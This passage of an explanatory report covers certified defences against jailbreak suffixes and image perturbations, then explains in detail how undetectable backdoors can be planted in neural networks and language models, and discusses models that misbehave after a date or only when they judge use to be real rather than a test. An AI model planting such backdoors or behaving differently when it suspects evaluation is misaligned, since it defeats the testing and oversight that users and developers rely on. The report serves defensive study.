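| 30% | 21 tokens | 1 token | 56.1% |
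| 50% | 15 tokens | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 tokens | 0 | 67.9% |

In direct tests, the defence cut GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2% when it kept 70% of tokens. This is evidence about the attacks Cheng and colleagues tried, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. The proof also compares prompts of equal length, so it covers replaced tokens but not an added suffix.

Deleting tokens, instead of hiding them in place, lets the certificate cover attacks that change the text's length. If a defence deletes each token with probability 90% and an attacker inserts one token, the inserted token is deleted in 90% of the copies. Those copies are distributed exactly like copies of the original text. A label that won 99% of the votes on the original therefore keeps at least 0.9 × 99%, or 89%, after one insertion and at least 53% after six. Similar calculations cover deletions and replacements.

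Long texts tolerate more deletion than short ones, so a fixed deletion rate gives up some of the possible protection. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) uses a higher rate for longer texts. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who adds a token also changes the deletion rate for all the others. The certificate accounts for this by checking every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to a given total.

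They tested the method on four tasks, such as recognising spam and judging whether film reviews are positive. Compared with earlier methods, the average certified radius grew by more than 50%, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most two percentage points. The number of texts that a typical certificate covers rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A few more edits are enough to produce an increase of that size, because each one multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly the vocabulary size times the text's length.

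These certificates cover every attack within the stated number of edits, including attacks designed against the defence. They apply to classifiers, which could screen prompts for a chatbot, but not to the chatbot's answers. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of edits is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning. An attacker can reword a whole request without changing its meaning, using more edits than any of these certificates allow. Changing a single word can also make a harmless request harmful, and a filter that gives both versions the same verdict is wrong about one of them.

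### Images and text together

If a model accepts both pictures and text, an attacker can pair a harmful request with an unrelated picture and alter the picture slightly until the model complies. Seferis and colleagues certify against this by adding Gaussian noise to the picture while leaving the text unchanged. A second language model labels each answer as harmful or not, which makes the system a two-label classifier to which the original theorem applies. They tested LLaVA 1.6, an openly available model, on a published set of harmful prompts and obtained radii similar to those of image classifiers.

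The certificate covers every small change to the picture but no change to the text. It also concerns only the majority of answers to noisy copies of the picture. At the edge of the radius, up to half of all these answers could be harmful, so a user who receives a single answer has much less protection than the word "certified" suggests. To prevent this, the developer would have to return a refusal or an answer that the judge has passed.

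Seferis and colleagues also prove that an imperfect judge doesn't weaken the certificate, as long as it errs less than half the time. Their proof assumes that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers equally often. If the judge instead misses 40% of harmful answers, never flags a harmless one, and passes 95% of all answers, then only about 92% of all answers are harmless. At a σ of 0.5, the true radius is then 0.69 instead of 0.82.

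Certifying the picture and the text separately does not protect against an attacker who changes both. Suppose a filter flags a harmful combination in 90% of noisy copies, and the worst allowed change to either part lowers this to 60%. The majority vote is then certified against a change to either part alone, but the two changes together could bring the share below half. Delattre and colleagues therefore calculate the worst case for changes to both at once. They add Gaussian noise to the picture, replace tokens at random in the part of the text where an attacker might add a suffix, and apply the Neyman–Pearson argument to the combined probabilities.

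Delattre and colleagues tested this on a safety filter called LLaVA-Guard, using memes in which the picture and the text are each harmless alone but hateful together. With a σ of 0.5, they could certify the filter on 38% of the examples against a picture change of length 0.5 combined with three added tokens. With five or more added tokens, they could certify almost nothing, and the suffix in the earlier example had 20. Each input took about 500 seconds on one graphics processor. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average certificate covered only a third of a token. They attribute this to how often one or two words decide whether a prompt is unsafe.

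These certificates cover all attacks within their limits, but they use an unusually low threshold. The filter must treat an input as unsafe if more than 4.6 in 100,000 noisy copies are flagged, rather than more than half. This makes the radii much larger. At σ = 1, a picture flagged in exactly half of its copies has a radius of 3.9 under the low threshold and zero under a majority vote. Delattre and colleagues report an average radius of 3.99 for noise on the picture alone.

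A filter with this threshold is also hard to run. If the flag rate is just above the threshold, 10,000 noisy copies would include a flagged one only about 37% of the time, and the filter would need around 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of finding one. It would also block any harmless input that LLaVA-Guard flags in one noisy copy out of 20,000.

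## Backdoors and models that recognise tests

An adversary who builds the model can hide failures that testing won't find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the company may have planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the output when the input contains a secret pattern. The company could then sell applicants a small edit to their forms, such as new final digits in the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

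### A backdoor built from a digital signature

In a simple version, the builder divides the input values into 128 groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The backdoor opens if every group whose bit is 1 has an odd number of positive values and every group whose bit is 0 has an even number. An ordinary input has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of opening it. The builder can make any input open it by changing the sign of at most one value per group, but anyone who reads the model's weights can find the secret bits and do the same.

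Goldwasser and colleagues prevent this with a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The signing key turns a message into a signature, and the verification key lets anyone check that signature. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a new valid signature, even after seeing many others. The builder puts only the verification key into the model, which then handles each input as follows:

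1. Treat one part of the input as a message, including one bit that names an output, and another part as a signature.
2. If the signature is valid for the message, return the output that the bit names.
3. Otherwise, return the original model's output.

Suppose the signature has 512 bits, the input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and each bit goes into the lowest binary digit of one pixel value. The key holder can then choose the output for any photograph by changing at most 513 of its 150,528 values, each by one brightness step out of 255.

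Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a builder can add this backdoor to a model produced by any training procedure. No efficient tester can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even by reading the weights. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which is true if there are one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). This assumption would be false if P equalled NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't contradict it, because one-way functions only have to resist polynomial-time methods.

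The same argument shows why the backdoor leaves every sampled failure rate unchanged. Drawing inputs from D is efficient, so if one draw in a billion contained a valid signature, anyone could forge a signature by drawing a few billion inputs. For common schemes, cryptographers expect forgery to take about 2¹²⁸ steps, so the backdoor can change p by only about 2⁻¹²⁸. When the backdoored model passes a random test, the claim p ≤ ε is therefore true, but it doesn't cover the inputs that the key holder will send. Guided sampling doesn't help either, because an almost valid signature has the same effect on the output as a random one, so the output doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to a valid signature.

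The backdoor can also make a classifier look robust when it isn't. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, and a builder added the signature backdoor to one of them. Every input would then have an adversarial example a few hundred tiny changes away, but no efficient attack could find one without the key. The classifier's accuracy could be 100% under every known attack even though it would misclassify every input the key holder altered.

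### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

The signature backdoor is black-box undetectable: no efficient tester who only queries the model can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. Someone who reads the weights may still notice that the network contains a signature checker. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient tester can recognise it even with all the weights and the training data. White-box undetectability also limits efficient tools that prove robustness. A sound tool can never certify the backdoored network, so it must also fail to certify almost all honest networks of the same kind, because otherwise a tester could use its verdicts to detect the backdoor.

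Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability for a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a random shift, and takes the cosine of 2π times the result. The builder picks a secret vector and draws the weights so that every unit's weighted sum of that vector is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding the vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips the sign of each hidden unit and so flips the network's output.

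The builder runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and cheats only when generating the random numbers. Detecting this would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with two ordinary Python libraries, which is good evidence that it is easy to build. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored networks, but this is only weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect, since they could try only a few of the possible tests.

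The secret vector is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one edited input next to its original can copy it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out the more serious weakness that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples for these networks. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no real advantage over an ordinary attacker.

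Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended white-box undetectability to any training method, with a trigger that observers can't copy. They assume that honest developers scramble their finished networks with indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it computationally infeasible to tell apart programs that behave the same way. Their version for language models hides the trigger in the wording of a text. Known obfuscation methods are far too slow for practical use, so the result mainly warns of what is possible, not of a current threat.

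### A backdoor that unlimited computation cannot reliably detect

All of these backdoors rely on limits to the tester's computing power. The construction that Bogdanov and colleagues published in July 2026 is statistically undetectable, which means that even a tester with unlimited computing power and all the weights can do only slightly better than guessing. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

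- The first layer multiplies n input values by a random matrix to get m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. The matrix entries follow a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
- The later layers never shrink or stretch distances by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as brightness steps.

The second condition excludes most ordinary classifiers, because they reduce many numbers to a few label scores.

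The builder picks a random list z of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and draws every row of the matrix so that its product with z is almost zero. Adding z to an input therefore barely changes the first layer's output, and the later layers can't turn this small change into a large one. This backdoor makes two distant inputs collide, giving them almost the same output, whereas the earlier backdoors give two nearby inputs different outputs. A system meant to detect changes to an image would miss this one. However, the key z doesn't let its holder choose the output.

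The distance between the distributions of honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so no test's chance of raising an alarm can differ by more than this between the two kinds of network. Bogdanov and colleagues also found that a simple test, adding up the squares of the matrix's entries, comes close to this limit. The sum averages mn for an honest matrix and about m less for a backdoored one, because each row has lost its component along z. Its standard deviation is about √(2mn). If n is a million and m is 1,000, a tester who uses the sum to guess whether a network has the backdoor will be right about 50.4% of the time.

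The compression also determines how useful the key is. If standard lattice problems are hard, the key holder's collisions are closer than any that others can efficiently find, by a factor that grows roughly as 2^(n/m). Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration network for pictures of clothing has n = 784 and m = 256, so 2^(n/m) is only about 8. The theorem also divides by other quantities, so it guarantees no advantage at this size. The simple test would identify such a network correctly about 58% of the time.

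In separate experiments on matrices with 100 inputs, the planted collisions were hundreds of millions of times closer than the closest ones that three other algorithms found. But those collisions were too close for the undetectability theorem to apply. A tester with unlimited computing power could recognise these matrices, and nobody has proved that an efficient tester could not.

### Sparse secrets in trained image classifiers

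*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) covers networks much more like the ones people download. The builder starts with a trained image classifier and changes only its final, fully connected layers. In each of these layers, the builder picks a secret direction that involves only a few of the layer's many inputs, and adds random multiples of it to some of the weights. The trigger is a small fixed change to the picture that produces a signal along the first secret direction. Each layer passes the signal to the next until it raises the score of the builder's chosen label.

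The builder also adds random noise to the same weights to hide the pattern. To find it, a tester would have to notice that the weights vary slightly more along one unknown direction than along the others. This is the sparse PCA problem, which researchers believe has no polynomial-time solution when the extra variation is small enough.

On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of pictures, depending on the network. Across all datasets, three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, which means they were right 56% of the time.

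The proof compares the backdoored network with a clean network that has the same kind of noise in its weights, not with the original. A cautious buyer could reject any network with unexplained noise. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noise alone doesn't change what the network does, so a detector that rejects a network with only the noise is rejecting a clean model.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one affects the results of ordinary tests. It lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A buyer could easily detect a drop of that size with a test on 10,000 pictures, but only if they knew the clean network's accuracy.

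### Defences that do not look for the backdoor

Cryptographic proofs can let a buyer confirm that a seller ran an agreed training program on agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because a seller can plant the backdoor with cosines by tampering with those alone. The buyer can supply the numbers, the seller can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The proof is also much harder to arrange when the buyer relies on the seller to design the training.

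Training the delivered model a little further may not remove a backdoor. In most versions of the signature backdoor, ordinary inputs never activate the signature checker, so training on them leaves its weights unchanged. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect any network with yes-or-no outputs from further training by running three copies and returning the majority output. Changing any single weight slightly can't change the majority, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent has no effect. But anyone who read the weights would easily notice three identical copies.

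A third defence averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input, much as randomized smoothing does. For outputs between −1 and 1 and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an edit of length r changes the average by at most

> e√2 × r/σ, or about 3.8 × r/σ.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the signature edit to the photograph has a length of at most √513/255, or 0.089. With a σ of 0.5, the edit can change the average by at most 0.68, less than the change of 2 needed to go from one extreme output to the other. This bound holds for any model, even one built by an adversary. The buyer then only has to test whether the averaged model is still accurate enough.

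The defence requires an upper limit on the size of the edit. A builder who knows σ can plan for larger edits, or use an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise. Increasing σ in response makes the model less accurate, and the noise needed to neutralise a backdoor could make the model useless.

### When a defender can recognise the trigger

Even if nobody can tell whether a model has a backdoor, a monitor might still recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

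1. The attacker chooses D and a clean model.
2. Chance draws a trigger from D.
3. The attacker builds a second model that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the clean model on at most a share ε of draws from D.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and must decide which.

The defender can win by predicting what the clean model would answer. It labels a small random sample with the model it received, uses the sample to predict the answer on the given input, and raises an alarm if the model's own answer is different. The sample must be large enough to predict well but small enough to avoid inputs on which the received model and the clean model differ.

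Suppose the models come from a family with a VC dimension of 10, and ε is one in a million. With about 3,000 samples, the prediction is wrong at most 0.33% of the time, and the samples include an altered answer at most 0.3% of the time. When these probabilities are larger, the defender can repeat the procedure with new samples and take a majority vote.

Christiano and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computation, the defender's chance of losing is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to a maximum of 50%, which is the chance of losing by guessing. Defence is therefore reliable only if ε is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension. For neural networks, the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so defending a model with a billion weights requires an ε well below one in a billion.

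The results are less favourable for defenders with limited computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn a family of models from examples, then an efficient defence exists for that family. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the family of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes scrambled programs.

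These results require a random trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger before choosing the clean model, the two models could be mirror images, and nobody could tell which answer was normal. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who designs the trigger, as in the signature backdoor.

### A model that waits for a date

A model could also behave well in every test and misbehave later without a key or a dishonest builder. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that works out the current year from its input, for example from the dates on newspaper articles, and behaves well until 2032, when it does something completely different. Verified training would not rule this out, because honest training might produce such a model by accident.

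If D consists of documents from before 2032, p is zero, and a billion clean tests would correctly support a very low upper limit on it. More samples from D don't help, because D is the wrong distribution. The change-of-distribution bound doesn't apply either, since inputs with no probability under D become common in 2032. A deployment record would look perfect until 2032, when every copy of the model would start to fail at about the same time.

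Testers could change the dates on old articles, but a capable model may notice that other details don't fit. Hilton suggests randomising the details that nobody can predict, such as the name of the president, so that at least some documents look convincing. Suppose the model checks three details, and a random choice passes each check one time in a thousand. Only one document in a billion would then trigger the failure, so random testing would need billions of documents to find one. Hilton hopes that mechanistic estimation could instead find the three checks in the weights and calculate what the model does when all three pass.

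Even randomising fails if the condition is cryptographic. A model could misbehave only on inputs whose SHA-256 hash begins with a long string of zeros. Testers can describe such inputs but can't efficiently produce one.

A model that can tell tests from real use could misbehave only in real use without needing a date as a trigger. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model distinguished tests from real use as well as GPT-5.2 did in OpenAI's study, and misbehaved whenever it judged a conversation to be real, its failure rate would be close to zero in tests and about 95% in real use.

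A model may still mistake some test prompts for real use. Suppose it completes 3 million tests without a failure, but takes only 1% of the prompts to be real use. At most 30,000 of the tests then provide evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the failure probability in real use rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. Testers can make this correction only if they know which prompts the model took to be real, and its written reasoning may not reveal that.
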